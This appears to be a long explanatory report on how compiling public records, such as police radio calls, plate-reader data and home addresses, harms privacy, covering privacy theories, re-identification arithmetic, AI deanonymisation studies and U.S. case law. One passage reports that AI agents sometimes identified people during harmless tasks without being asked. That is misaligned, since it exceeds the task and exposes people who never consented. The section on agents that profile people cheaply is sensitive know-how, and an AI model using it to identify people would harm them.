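Violence prompted the better-known restrictions on home addresses. In July 2020 a lawyer who had brought a case before Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, went to her home, killed her son Daniel Anderl and wounded her husband. Salas said the gunman had compiled a dossier on her family. That November New Jersey passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers have their home addresses removed from websites. Companies have challenged the law in court. Congress gave federal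 judges and their families similar protection in 2022.

In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state legislator, and her husband at their home, and wounded another legislator and his wife. Prosecutors said the suspect's notebooks listed people-search websites. These sites had for years used ordinary databases to combine property records and other sources into profiles, which they sold. After the shootings, officials in several states, including North Dakota, took lawmakers' home addresses off official websites.

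These laws protect people according to their jobs. A 2026 Washington bill on licensing records instead addresses aggregation directly. It would exempt records about confidential plates, driver's licences and identity cards that could reveal someone's sex designation "alone or in combination with any other records," according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SSB 6081* (2026). That wording fits the problem well but is difficult to apply, because a clerk would have to know what other records a requester could find.

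### Why the restrictions took different forms

| Data | Who compiled it | Role of AI | Main restriction | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft positions and owners | Volunteers and tracking sites | Small | Owners can hide their details on request | The signals |
| Plate images in Washington | Police and Flock | Software reads the plates | Exemption from records requests; some cameras switched off | Yearly figures and camera locations |
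| Plate search logs | A campaign website | Not needed | More redaction | Logs with details missing |
| Home addresses | People-search companies | Not needed | Removal for judges and some other officials | Most other people's addresses |
| Federal court files | Courts, by putting files online | None | Redaction; some files readable in full only at the courthouse | Most of each file |

Somebody sought a restriction in each of these disputes, so we can't tell from them how often cheap compilation leads to no restriction, but they help explain why the outcomes differ.

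One reason is who controls the source. The FAA can't close the aircraft signal without undermining the safety system that depends on it, but a city can turn off its own cameras and a police department can encrypt its own radio. Switching off cameras is the most complete restriction in the table because it ends police use of the data as well as public access. Police lose much less with encryption, because officers can still hear one another. An agency that finds public access troublesome therefore has less reason to hesitate before encrypting its radio than before giving up its cameras.

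Another reason is that aircraft owners have trade associations to lobby for them, and judges and legislators have direct access to the people who write laws. These groups won protection that individuals can request in advance. That arrangement would be hard to copy for police radio, because people rarely know beforehand that they will need to call 911.

AI could still lead to new restrictions on flight data. Sweeney expects that machine learning could identify an aircraft behind a temporary code by comparing its routes, speeds and altitudes with past flights. Trackers now do much of that work by hand, so the temporary codes protect owners partly by making identification slow. If software made it fast, owners would have a new reason to ask Congress for more protection. Unlike their demands in 2000 and 2024, that one would be a response to AI.

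## How can compiling public facts harm someone?

Compiling public facts can reveal something that no single fact does, or bring the facts to someone who will use them to do harm. A month of licence plate sightings could do both by revealing a driver's routine to a violent former partner. Privacy scholars disagree about what makes compilation wrong, and their theories would lead to different rules for police radio.

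### Three calls to one address

Suppose a woman, her boyfriend and her brother rent a house together, and dispatchers send someone there three times in eighteen months. First, the woman's employer asks police to check on her because she has missed two days of work. Six months later, a neighbour reports the couple shouting. The last time, dispatchers send an ambulance for a 34-year-old man who has overdosed. They read out the address each time but never a name.

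Someone who hears one of these calls learns little about the household, but a landlord who finds all three on a website might picture a violent boyfriend with a drug habit and refuse to renew the lease. The landlord would be wrong about the drugs, because it was the brother who overdosed, after misreading the label on a painkiller.

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, the law professor Daniel Solove set out to replace a vague idea of privacy with a list of specific problems, including aggregation. He argues, in a passage reproduced in Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, that combined data can reveal things that a person "did not expect would be known" when someone collected each piece. He lists aggregation under the processing of information, separately from the problems caused by spreading it. On this account, the landlord creates a privacy problem by combining the three calls, even if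 he never shows anyone the result.

A single call can raise other problems on Solove's list, such as disclosure. A blogger's summary, *A Taxonomy of Privacy (Solove, 2005)*, defines disclosure as revealing true information that affects how others judge someone's character. An alert about the overdose could do that even if it didn't mention the earlier calls.

Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting it came from. Some norms govern what people may reveal in a setting, and others govern who may pass it on. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), a blog post about the theory, gives the example of a doctor who may describe a patient's symptoms to a colleague to help with a diagnosis but may not give the patient's name. Nissenbaum (2007) includes people's roles among the theory's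 key elements. For example, an ambulance crew needs to know about a tenant's overdose, but the landlord doesn't.

Woodrow Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, build on Nissenbaum's work but ask a more practical question: how hard is the information to find and understand? They call online information obscure if it lacks at least one of four things:

- search visibility, meaning that people can find it with a search engine;
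- unprotected access, meaning that no password or privacy setting keeps people out;
- identification, meaning that something links it to a particular person;
- clarity, meaning that outsiders can understand it.

Obscurity is a matter of degree, and they want courts to weigh the four factors case by case. They wrote about websites, but the factors also fit radio. Someone with a scanner can hear the overdose call, but nobody can search for it later, and it may be full of codes. An AI alert app translates it into plain English and marks the house on a map. If the app also keeps an archive that users can search by address, very little obscurity remains.

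The table applies the three theories to four ways of using the calls.

| Use of the calls | Solove on aggregation | Nissenbaum | Hartzog and Stutzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers see all three on their way to a fourth | Aggregation, though perhaps justified | Acceptable | Still obscure to outsiders |
| An app tells neighbours about the overdose, then deletes the alert | No aggregation | Probably a violation | Less obscure for a while |
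| The landlord keeps all three in a private file | Aggregation | A violation | Still obscure to everyone else |
| A website lets anyone search calls by address | Aggregation | A violation | Hardly obscure at all |

These differences affect which remedies make sense. CrimeRadar removes entries after two weeks, which restores some obscurity, but on Nissenbaum's account this comes too late because the neighbours have already read about the overdose. Blocking searches by address would prevent much of the aggregation that worries Solove, but it would not stop the first alert from reaching the neighbours.

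Nissenbaum's theory gives a clear answer only if people agree on the norm. For the overdose, they might look to medicine, where strangers don't normally learn about a patient's treatment. For the shouting, someone could argue that Americans have listened to police radio for about a century, so the norm is that neighbours may hear. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses data that such norms may not cover, such as GPS coordinates, which seem to mean nothing on their own. Aircraft positions raise the same difficulty.

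Hartzog and Stutzman's theory is easier to apply, but they say that information likely to cause serious and irreparable harm needs stronger protection than obscurity, such as confidentiality. They offer obscurity as a compromise for less sensitive material. For example, a court could let a public record stay online on condition that search engines can't find it.

### How few facts identify a person

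The dispatchers never named anyone in the house, but a few ordinary facts can single out one person. EFF explains how to measure this in bits. Each bit halves the number of people who could match, and a fact supplies

bits = −log₂(the share of people for whom it is true).

Singling out one of 330 million Americans takes log₂(330,000,000), or about 28.3 bits.

Knowing that someone lives in a particular postal area of 8,000 people provides log₂(330,000,000 ÷ 8,000), or 15.3 bits of information about who they are. Knowing their sex provides 1 bit. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts a full birth date at 14.9 bits, 8.5 from the day of the year and 6.4 from age. If the three facts are independent, they provide about 31 bits, nearly 3 more than needed to identify one person among 330 million.

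Even so, two people can share all three facts by chance. If a birth date carries 14.9 bits of information, there are about 61,000 equally likely combinations of birth date and sex. With 8,000 residents distributed randomly among them, each resident has about an 88 percent chance of being the only one with their combination. *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* reports about 85 percent for an area of 9,330 people.

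In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87 percent of Americans had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date. The share fell to 53 percent when town replaced ZIP code and to 18 percent when county did, according to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found a lower share. Using the 2000 census, he estimated that 63.3 percent of people were unique by ZIP code, sex and full birth date. His estimate for 1990 was 61 percent, and he could not explain why it differed from Latanya Sweeney's result because he lacked details of her method. The 2000 share fell to 4.2 percent when he used only the month and year of birth, and to 0.2 percent when he used only the year.

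Real facts usually supply less information than the simple calculation suggests. One reason is that more people live in crowded postal areas than in small ones, so a ZIP code supplies 13.8 bits on average rather than 15.3. The lower figure corresponds to an area of about 23,000 people. Repeating the calculation for an area of that size lowers the share of people who are unique from 88 percent to about 69 percent, much closer to Golle's figure.

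Facts also overlap, so the information they provide can't simply be added up. EFF calculates that learning someone is a Capricorn provides 3.6 bits of identifying information, but only 1.6 if you already know they were born in December, and none if you know their birthday. People of the same age also cluster in certain places. In Golle's data, a 19-year-old woman in one ZIP code in College Station, Texas, a university town, had the same age, sex and ZIP code as 3,744 others.

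*33 bits nonsense* (2011), from the technology think tank ITIF, accepts the basic idea behind this arithmetic but disputes the conclusions privacy advocates draw from it. One gap is that even when someone's details are unique in a census, a searcher can name them only with a list that links those details to a name. Latanya Sweeney tried to name 579 volunteers in a DNA project who had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, she succeeded with 241, or 42 percent (*Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, 2013).

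Dispatch calls make it much easier to identify someone because they include an address. An address with three residents provides 26.7 of the 28.3 bits required. The remaining 1.6 bits are needed to tell apart the woman, her boyfriend and her brother, and "34-year-old man" is enough to identify one of the men unless they are the same age. Leaving names off the radio therefore protects this household only from people who don't know the residents and won't look up the address.

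### What language models can infer and link

People used to have to find identifying facts by reading, which took time. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could do much of this work. They labelled 520 Reddit profiles by hand for eight traits, including age, income and location, and asked nine models to infer the traits from the users' comments. The models' first guesses were right up to 85 percent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. When one commenter complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", GPT-4 inferred that the person lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

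Later systems have reached similar accuracy with less human help. Researchers checked 1,000 traits that AI agents had inferred about Reddit users and found that 85 to 100 percent were correct in each group they reported (*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025)). *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that inferred eight traits with 86.7 percent success on a standard test and traced nearly every guess to particular posts. Removing those posts reduced its success substantially more than removing the same number at random, so a person might regain some privacy by deleting a few posts.

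These percentages can hide large differences in harm. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) points out that most such tests don't distinguish coarse guesses from detailed or sensitive ones. A correct guess about someone's country exposes much less than one about their neighbourhood.

Working out who wrote something is harder than inferring a trait. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to find each person on the web. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

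They also tested 987 LinkedIn profiles against a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they required 99 percent of the system's matches to be correct, it found the right account for 45.1 percent of the profiles. An older method, which they adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found the right account for only 0.1 percent, even when they required only 90 percent of its matches to be correct.

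Another of their experiments shows that people become easier to identify as facts about them accumulate. The researchers split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets and had the system match users across the sets using only those discussions. They required 90 percent of its matches to be correct. The system matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned just one of the same films in both sets, and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more films in common.

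Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may overstate how often the method would succeed with the wider public, because people who link their accounts openly probably reveal more than people who want to stay anonymous. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to generalize better, because a well-calibrated system can decline to answer when it lacks evidence.

Agents may also identify people when nobody asks them to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during harmless tasks, and did so more often when asked to. On the sparsest version of the Netflix problem, the agents identified 79.2 percent of people, compared with 56.0 percent for an older method.

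AI systems can use web searches to identify people from interviews, but their measured success depends heavily on the test. In *AgentDoxx* (October 2026), Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public information about real people and had models search the web to identify them. The five best set-ups identified 47 to 48 percent. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and released, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. The generated interviews were based on people who had publicised themselves online, and nobody outside Anthropic could check every answer for the real ones.

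Common defences gave limited protection. Wen and Li used standard software to mask names, places and organisations in 143 of the invented interviews. Models had already identified the speaker in all of these, and at least one model still did so in 85.3 percent of them after masking. Instructing the models to protect privacy cut their average accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent, but in 37 percent of the answers that withheld a name, the model's search had already found it.

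The errors can hurt people who have nothing to do with the text. In six of the set-ups, the model's confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy, with 89 to 97 percent of high-confidence names correct, compared with 18 to 45 percent of all names given. A careful user could discard the other names, but a careless or malicious one might keep them. Wen and Li found that when models missed the right name in their search results, they usually named a specific wrong person instead.

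Someone who already knows a person's name can use the same kind of agent to build a profile of them. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. One version found an average of 96 facts about each person in 21 minutes, and 93 percent were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct. The researchers put the agent's cost at under $3 a person. An expert paid $20 an hour would cost about $6, so the agent's main advantage was finding six times as many facts. But roughly seven of the 96 would be wrong, and the landlord in the example would have no easy way to tell which. The researchers chose academics because so much about them is online, so most people's profiles would probably contain fewer facts.

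None of these experiments used police radio. Dispatch transcripts contain far more errors than typed comments, which would make inferences less reliable. But the dispatcher reads out the address of the overdose, so software doesn't need to deduce it. An ordinary database is enough to match all three calls to the house. A language model would matter more for turning muffled audio into searchable text, and for writing the plausible but false story that connects the calls.

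### Objections to restricting compilation

In the Reporters Committee case, the Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in compiled criminal records. Jane Kirtley, a media law scholar whom Hartzog and Stutzman quote, criticised the Court's reasoning, arguing that moving records from paper to a computer should not alter their "inherently public nature". On her view, if each call to the house was public, a list of the calls is public too.

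The list contains no new calls, but it gives people a basis for conclusions, which can be accurate and intrusive or, like the landlord's, false. The film experiment produced accurate, intrusive conclusions. No single film was secret, but ten together often identified the writer. Lermen and colleagues accept that their system relies on clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but argue that it reduces the effort required. That is a sound answer to Kirtley if privacy is judged by what is likely to happen to people. It won't persuade someone who thinks a record is either public or private, however hard it is to find.

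Nobody knows how much harm compilation does. These experiments measured how often software could identify people, but none followed people to see whether they lost a job or a home. The technical blog Low Entropy argues that no single statistic is a good basis for privacy analysis, including entropy, the measure behind the count of bits. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who rated profiles combined from many sources as more invasive than single facts but disagreed widely on whether investigating public information invades privacy at all.

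Supporters of restrictions can point to extreme cases, such as the gunman who compiled a dossier on Judge Salas's family. These cases show that the harm can be terrible, but not that it is common. Ordinary harm is hard to detect. If the landlord declines to renew the lease, the household will probably never learn that he had looked up their calls. The lack of measured harm is therefore weak evidence that little harm occurs, but without measurements legislators can't say how much harm a restriction would prevent.

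Obscurity also favours people who can afford to search. An essay from Stanford CIS (2013) concedes that competent, determined searchers with the right tools will find the information, while less committed people will give up. A company that screens tenants could therefore buy the household's history even if a neighbour or a small newspaper could not.

Hartzog and Stutzman reply that modest protection still has value, because many people want to hide information from particular audiences rather than from everyone. They would also regulate commercial data brokers that collect obscure information. AI reduces both the inequality and the protection, since almost anyone can afford a $3 search. A law that restricted public apps but not brokers would restore the advantage of those who can pay. Nissenbaum avoids this problem by asking whether a landlord should have the information, regardless of how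 much he spent to get it.

Finally, officials can use privacy to protect themselves. *Visionary Pragmatism and the Value of Privacy in the Twenty-First Century* (Citron and Henry, 2010) cites Judge Richard Posner's complaint that privacy lets people conceal "discreditable facts". For police, those might include slow responses or repeated failures to act. The public often learns of such facts through compilation, as it did with the South Carolina lieutenant's 62 licence plate searches, which would have looked unremarkable one at a time.

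Nissenbaum's emphasis on roles offers a partial reply. An officer's decisions on duty are public business in a way that a patient's overdose is not, so the same theory can support publishing the decisions and withholding the overdose. But someone has to decide which norms apply, and an agency deciding this for its own records has an obvious interest in defining privacy broadly.

The household shows why the two kinds of information are hard to separate. Suppose police were slow to respond to the shouting, and a reporter wants to know whether they neglect addresses they have visited before. She needs to link the calls to each house, and those links expose the people inside. The agency could replace every address with a code that stays the same from call to call, so she could count repeat visits without seeing where they happened. That would stop a stranger from looking up the house, but a neighbour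 who remembered the night the ambulance came could find that call in the data and use its code to find the other two.

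## When may government withhold compiled information?

Federal agencies may withhold a compiled record about a private person, even when every entry in it is public somewhere, if the record reveals little about the agency's own work. Under that rule, a request for every call to one house would probably fail, while a request for response times across a city would have a much better chance. Separate Fourth Amendment rulings limit how police may gather records of people's movements. In both sets of cases, judges have accepted that a compilation can reveal more than its parts. But neither set gives anyone a right to hear police radio or restrains a private company such as the one behind CrimeRadar.

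### The FBI's file on Charles Medico

The leading case on compiled records began when a CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal histories, or rap sheets, of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described the family's company as dominated by organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The requesters relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles anyone to a federal agency's records unless an exemption applies. The FBI released three of the files after their subjects died. The Reporters Committee says that it sued in 1979 and that the FBI never released the file of the last surviving brother, Charles.

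The dispute narrowed over the next ten years. The Justice Department said it had no record of financial crimes by Charles Medico and refused to say whether it had records of other crimes. The requesters wanted only information that was already public record, and argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in it.

In *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the journalists seeking Medico's FBI rap sheet. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven of them, saw "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses, county archives and police stations around the country and a single computerised summary. He noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries, even though the individual events in them were public, and that nobody would need FOIA to get a rap sheet if rap sheets were freely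 available. He also observed that computers preserve information people would otherwise forget. The FBI kept each rap sheet until its subject turned 80. The Court used the government's phrase, "practical obscurity", for the privacy Medico would lose if his rap sheet were released.

The exemption covers law enforcement records whose release could cause an "unwarranted" invasion of privacy, so the Court also had to decide what would make an invasion warranted. Stevens wrote that this depends on whether the record would show people "what their government is up to", not on who requests it or why. A reporter therefore has the same rights as a neighbour or an employer. Medico's rap sheet failed this test because a conviction would reveal nothing directly about how the congressman had behaved or why the Defense Department had awarded the contracts. Stevens suggested asking that department for its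 contract records instead.

The Court then turned this reasoning into a general rule that requests for a private citizen's rap sheet fail without judges weighing the circumstances of each one. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that Medico's file should stay closed but objected to the rule. He imagined a candidate for Congress whose rap sheet showed a conviction for tax fraud five years earlier. Stevens's rule protects only private citizens, so it may not cover that candidate, but courts would then have to decide who counts as a private citizen.

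The Justice Department's newsletter, in *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), called the ruling "a strikingly broad victory for the Government". In *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, a reference entry on the case, the media lawyer David Schulz emphasises that the Court recognised a privacy interest in compiled details and narrowed the public interest that could outweigh it. The second change may matter more to reporters, because a record's news value now counts only if the news is about the agency.

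### Records about a household and the police

Medico's rap sheet was almost entirely about him, while a list of police calls to a house contains information about both the household and how the police responded. The 1989 test therefore gives reasons both to release such a list and to withhold it.

Stevens drew on a 1976 case that offers a way to separate the two. Law students had asked for summaries of disciplinary hearings at the Air Force Academy, which had posted them on 40 noticeboards, usually without names. The Court held that the students could have the summaries with identifying details removed, because readers could see how the academy enforced its rules without knowing the cadets' names. Former classmates might still recognise a cadet from the remaining details, so the justices approved an order that let the trial judge remove more, and withhold the summaries if that wasn't enough.

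Like those classmates, a neighbour who remembers the night of the overdose could recognise the call even if the agency replaces addresses with codes. The agency could make the call harder for her to find by releasing only the month of each call and how many minutes officers took to arrive. A reporter could still compare response times, but in a small town with one overdose that month, the neighbour might still recognise the house.

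FOIA applies only to federal agencies, so this reasoning doesn't bind a city police department. State records laws do, and their wording varies.

### Home addresses, death photographs and mugshots

The Supreme Court extended the 1989 ruling to much simpler facts in *Department of Defense v. FLRA* (1994). Two unions wanted the home addresses of federal employees they represented. Anyone could have found many of the addresses in telephone directories or voter lists, but the Court held that the employees still had a privacy interest in them. There was almost no public interest in disclosure to weigh against it, since an address reveals nothing about how an agency works. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg accepted that the result followed from precedent, but observed that Congress had not written the 1989 test into the statute.

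*National Archives v. Favish* (2004) made the test harder to pass. Five investigations had found that Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer, killed himself. Allan Favish, a lawyer who doubted that finding, asked for photographs of the body. The Court held that Foster's family had a privacy interest of their own. It also held that someone who wants private material to expose official wrongdoing must produce evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe the wrongdoing might have happened.

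The *Favish* requirement discourages speculative requests for painful images, but it is a serious obstacle when misconduct shows up only in the compiled record, as with the South Carolina lieutenant's 62 licence plate searches. A requester can't easily produce evidence of a pattern before seeing the records that contain it. Removing the names of the people searched for would often avoid the problem, because the requirement applies only when release would invade somebody's privacy.

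In 1996 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan and three other states, held that defendants had no privacy interest in their booking photographs while their cases were under way. The court reasoned that they had already appeared in open court under their own names. It overruled that decision in *Detroit Free Press v. Department of Justice* (2016), in which a newspaper had asked for photographs of four police officers charged with bribery and drug offences. The majority said the 1996 judges could not have known that booking photographs would remain online for decades. Courts must now weigh the harm to the person photographed against the public interest in releasing the picture.

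The court recognised a privacy interest in the photographs, where it had found none twenty years earlier, because copying and searching had become easy. The first people to benefit were police officers accused of abusing their position, the kind of outcome that worries critics of the 1989 ruling.

### When police compile people's movements

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search. If looking up someone's past movements isn't legally a "search," they don't need one. For a long time, movements in public had little protection. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin with the help of a radio beeper. The Supreme Court ruled that this wasn't a search, because anyone could have watched the car on the road. It left open whether "different constitutional principles" would apply if police became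 able to watch everyone.

In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the case of Antoine Jones, whose car police had tracked by GPS for 28 days. The judges reasoned that strangers might see any one of his trips, but nobody would see all of them. They compared the month of movements to a rap sheet, citing the Medico case. This idea became known as the mosaic theory, which holds that many small observations that are not searches individually can amount to one when police put them together. The name came from government lawyers, who had long argued in national security cases that harmless-looking documents could reveal a secret in combination.

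The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but on the narrower ground that police had trespassed by attaching the device to the car. Five justices, in two separate opinions, concluded that long-term tracking invades privacy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that four weeks was surely too long but did not set a limit. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought that even short-term monitoring could reveal a great deal, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic.

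In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied similar reasoning to mobile phone companies' records of which masts a customer's phone had used. It ruled that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, and declined to decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

In 2020, Baltimore police tested a broader kind of surveillance, using planes to photograph about 90 percent of the city during daylight. Each person appeared only as a dot, but analysts could identify people by following a dot to a house or matching it with footage from cameras on the ground. In 2021, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland and Virginia, ruled that using the images was a search because of what police could infer by combining them with other data.

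### How much compilation is too much?

The mosaic theory explains why 28 days of tracking can be more invasive than 28 separate glimpses, but it doesn't establish when an officer needs a warrant. If one day of tracking is acceptable without a warrant, it is hard to say why the second, fifth or seventh day should make the difference. Courts would also need to decide which observations to consider together.

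The Supreme Court considered this problem in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). A man had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, and witnesses had seen him apparently talking on a phone. Police obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. Police narrowed the list to nine, got two hours of location data for each, and then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

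The government argued that two hours was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the idea of an exempt period. If the limit were six hours, she asked, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then make another request starting at 12:30? Could state and federal investigators each take the full six hours? She also argued that courts had never excused a search for being short. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. And because Google's database held everything, police could pick the two hours that interested them most after the event, so a short request didn't mean their power to watch people was limited.

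NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that this ruling concerned a few hours of records, rather than the days or months at issue in the earlier one. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that police had conducted a search, because he regarded the location history as Chatrie's property. But he asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade privacy when an officer could lawfully follow someone for the same two hours. Kagan's point about hindsight is the best answer, because an officer on foot has to choose whom to follow before anything happens, while the service had already recorded the locations of everyone who used it.

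Alito, who had helped introduce the distinction between long and short tracking in 2012, dissented. He accepted that a time limit would be hard to set but argued that the majority had only replaced that problem with another. Bank records can also reveal someone's religion, politics and medical appointments, yet police can still get them without a warrant. He is right that the ruling leaves a gap. The majority avoided setting a limit on hours of phone data, but courts must now decide which other databases are revealing enough to receive the same treatment.

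### Plate readers between two precedents

Licence plate readers are the hardest case because they record only on public roads but compile the movements of nearly every driver who passes. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, decided in January 2026, five months before the phone ruling, Judge Mark Davis upheld the use of 176 cameras by police in Norfolk, Virginia. The cameras had photographed one plaintiff's car about 475 times in four and a half months and the other's about 325 times. Davis accepted that such a network could become too intrusive, but wrote that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

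On 1 October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ruled the other way in the drug trafficking case against Melisa Kyle. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, reports that Hill relied heavily on the phone ruling, and that most earlier courts had allowed warrantless plate searches. A deputy had looked up Kyle's car, in Hill's words, "for no apparent reason" except its California plate, and the system returned a month of sightings.

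A federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive the following month. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis relied on the principle that drivers on public roads can't expect privacy in their movements from place to place. None of these three decisions binds other courts.

The amount of data doesn't explain the results, as a rough count of recorded locations shows.

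| Case | Data | Period | Locations per person | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | Phone company records | 7 days | About 700 | Yes |
| Chatrie | Google location history | 2 hours | About 60 | Yes |
| Norfolk | Plate readers | 21 days | About 40–60 | No |
| Kyle | Plate readers | A month | More than 50 | Yes |

The first three counts are estimates from averages: 101 records a day for Carpenter, one every two minutes for Chatrie, and two or three complete plate readings a day for the Norfolk drivers. Norfolk's police normally keep the data for 21 days.

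Chatrie's phone and the Norfolk cameras produced similar numbers of readings, but the phone's readings formed a continuous trail that could lead into a home. The cameras recorded separate moments on the road, often miles apart. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie decision actually means for ALPR technology* stresses this difference and the fact that the Chatrie ruling never mentions plate readers. Flock makes the cameras, so it has an obvious interest, but both points are correct.

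The Norfolk and Oklahoma results are harder to reconcile. One difference is that nobody had looked up the Norfolk plaintiffs' plates outside the lawsuit, while the Oklahoma deputy had searched Kyle's history across several states with little reason to suspect her. The Norfolk plaintiffs appealed. According to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, the ACLU and two other groups filed a brief in April 2026 arguing that the system combines individual sightings into sprawling, interconnected databases. The Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case, will consider that argument now that the phone ruling is in force.

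### Why neither line reaches a private app

FOIA governs what federal agencies must release, and the Fourth Amendment limits government searches. CrimeRadar's owner is neither a federal agency nor a police force, so it can compile a house's history from open police radio without violating either. Stevens noted in 1989 that privacy under FOIA is a separate question from whether someone can sue over a publication or invoke the Constitution.

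The two lines of cases also affect government power in opposite ways. In the phone case, judges restricted what police could do without a judge's approval because compiled information can reveal so much. In Medico's case, the same reasoning gave the FBI grounds to refuse a request. An agency that cites the location cases to justify closing its own records is using an argument that judges developed to protect people from the police.

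### Is there a right to listen live?

The Supreme Court has never recognised a constitutional right to hear police radio, and its rulings on press access make one unlikely. In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a broadcaster wanted to film the part of a jail in Alameda County, California, where a prisoner had killed himself. The sheriff refused, and the Court sided with him. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Constitution doesn't give anyone a right of access to information the government controls. The press has no greater right than the public. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* makes the same point about crime records closed to the public.

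Two years later the Court made an exception, holding that the public has a right to attend criminal trials. It later developed a two-part test for related proceedings, based on whether the process has traditionally been open and whether public access helps it work well.

Listeners could reasonably argue that a century of public listening satisfies the first part, although by the 1930s police were already trying to keep the public from hearing them. The second part is harder to meet because dispatchers can send an ambulance equally well with nobody listening, whereas jurors and witnesses may behave better in front of the public. Public listening does help people judge the police afterwards, but that is a different benefit from improving the dispatching itself. The Supreme Court has also applied this test only to court proceedings, which are very different from a live radio channel.

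The Court was even less sympathetic to commercial users of police data. In *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting* (1999), it rejected a broad challenge to a California law that released arrested people's addresses for journalism or research but not for marketing. The majority noted that California could have withheld the addresses from everyone. An agency that may withhold information can therefore sometimes release it only for selected purposes, but excluding a news outlet for criticising the police would be much harder to defend.

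### Getting the recording later

Encrypting a channel protects the signal between radios but doesn't erase the dispatch centre's recording. State law, not encryption, determines whether that recording is a public record, and the states differ widely.

Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in a 1996 case against Hamilton County that recordings of 911 calls are public records, which agencies must release promptly. The ruling concerned telephone calls, but it shows how much disclosure a state can require. If police chiefs in Cincinnati, which is in Hamilton County, encrypt dispatch radio as they have discussed, residents could still request recordings of the 911 calls that prompted the dispatches.

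Pennsylvania takes nearly the opposite approach. Its Right-to-Know Law exempts recordings of telephone and radio traffic received by emergency dispatchers, although an agency or court may release a 911 recording if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in withholding it. The exemption does not cover "time response logs", which show when calls came in and when crews responded. A state appeals court held in 2011 that these logs must include a location, which may be the nearest cross street instead of the address. This is close to the distinction the Supreme Court drew in Medico's case, because the public can see how the agency performed without getting most of what callers said.

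California generally requires police to disclose the time, substance and location of calls for help, unless disclosure would endanger someone or an investigation. But state law allows cities to destroy recordings of radio traffic after 100 days. A resident who learns of a possible failure four months later may be able to get the call log but no recording of what officers said.

Even a generous records law is a poor substitute for live radio in an emergency, because a requester has to know that something happened, identify the right recording and wait while staff remove restricted information. But an official recording may be better than a scanner for judging how police handled a call last month, because it is complete and free of an AI model's transcription errors.

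### Does obscurity still matter when searching is cheap?

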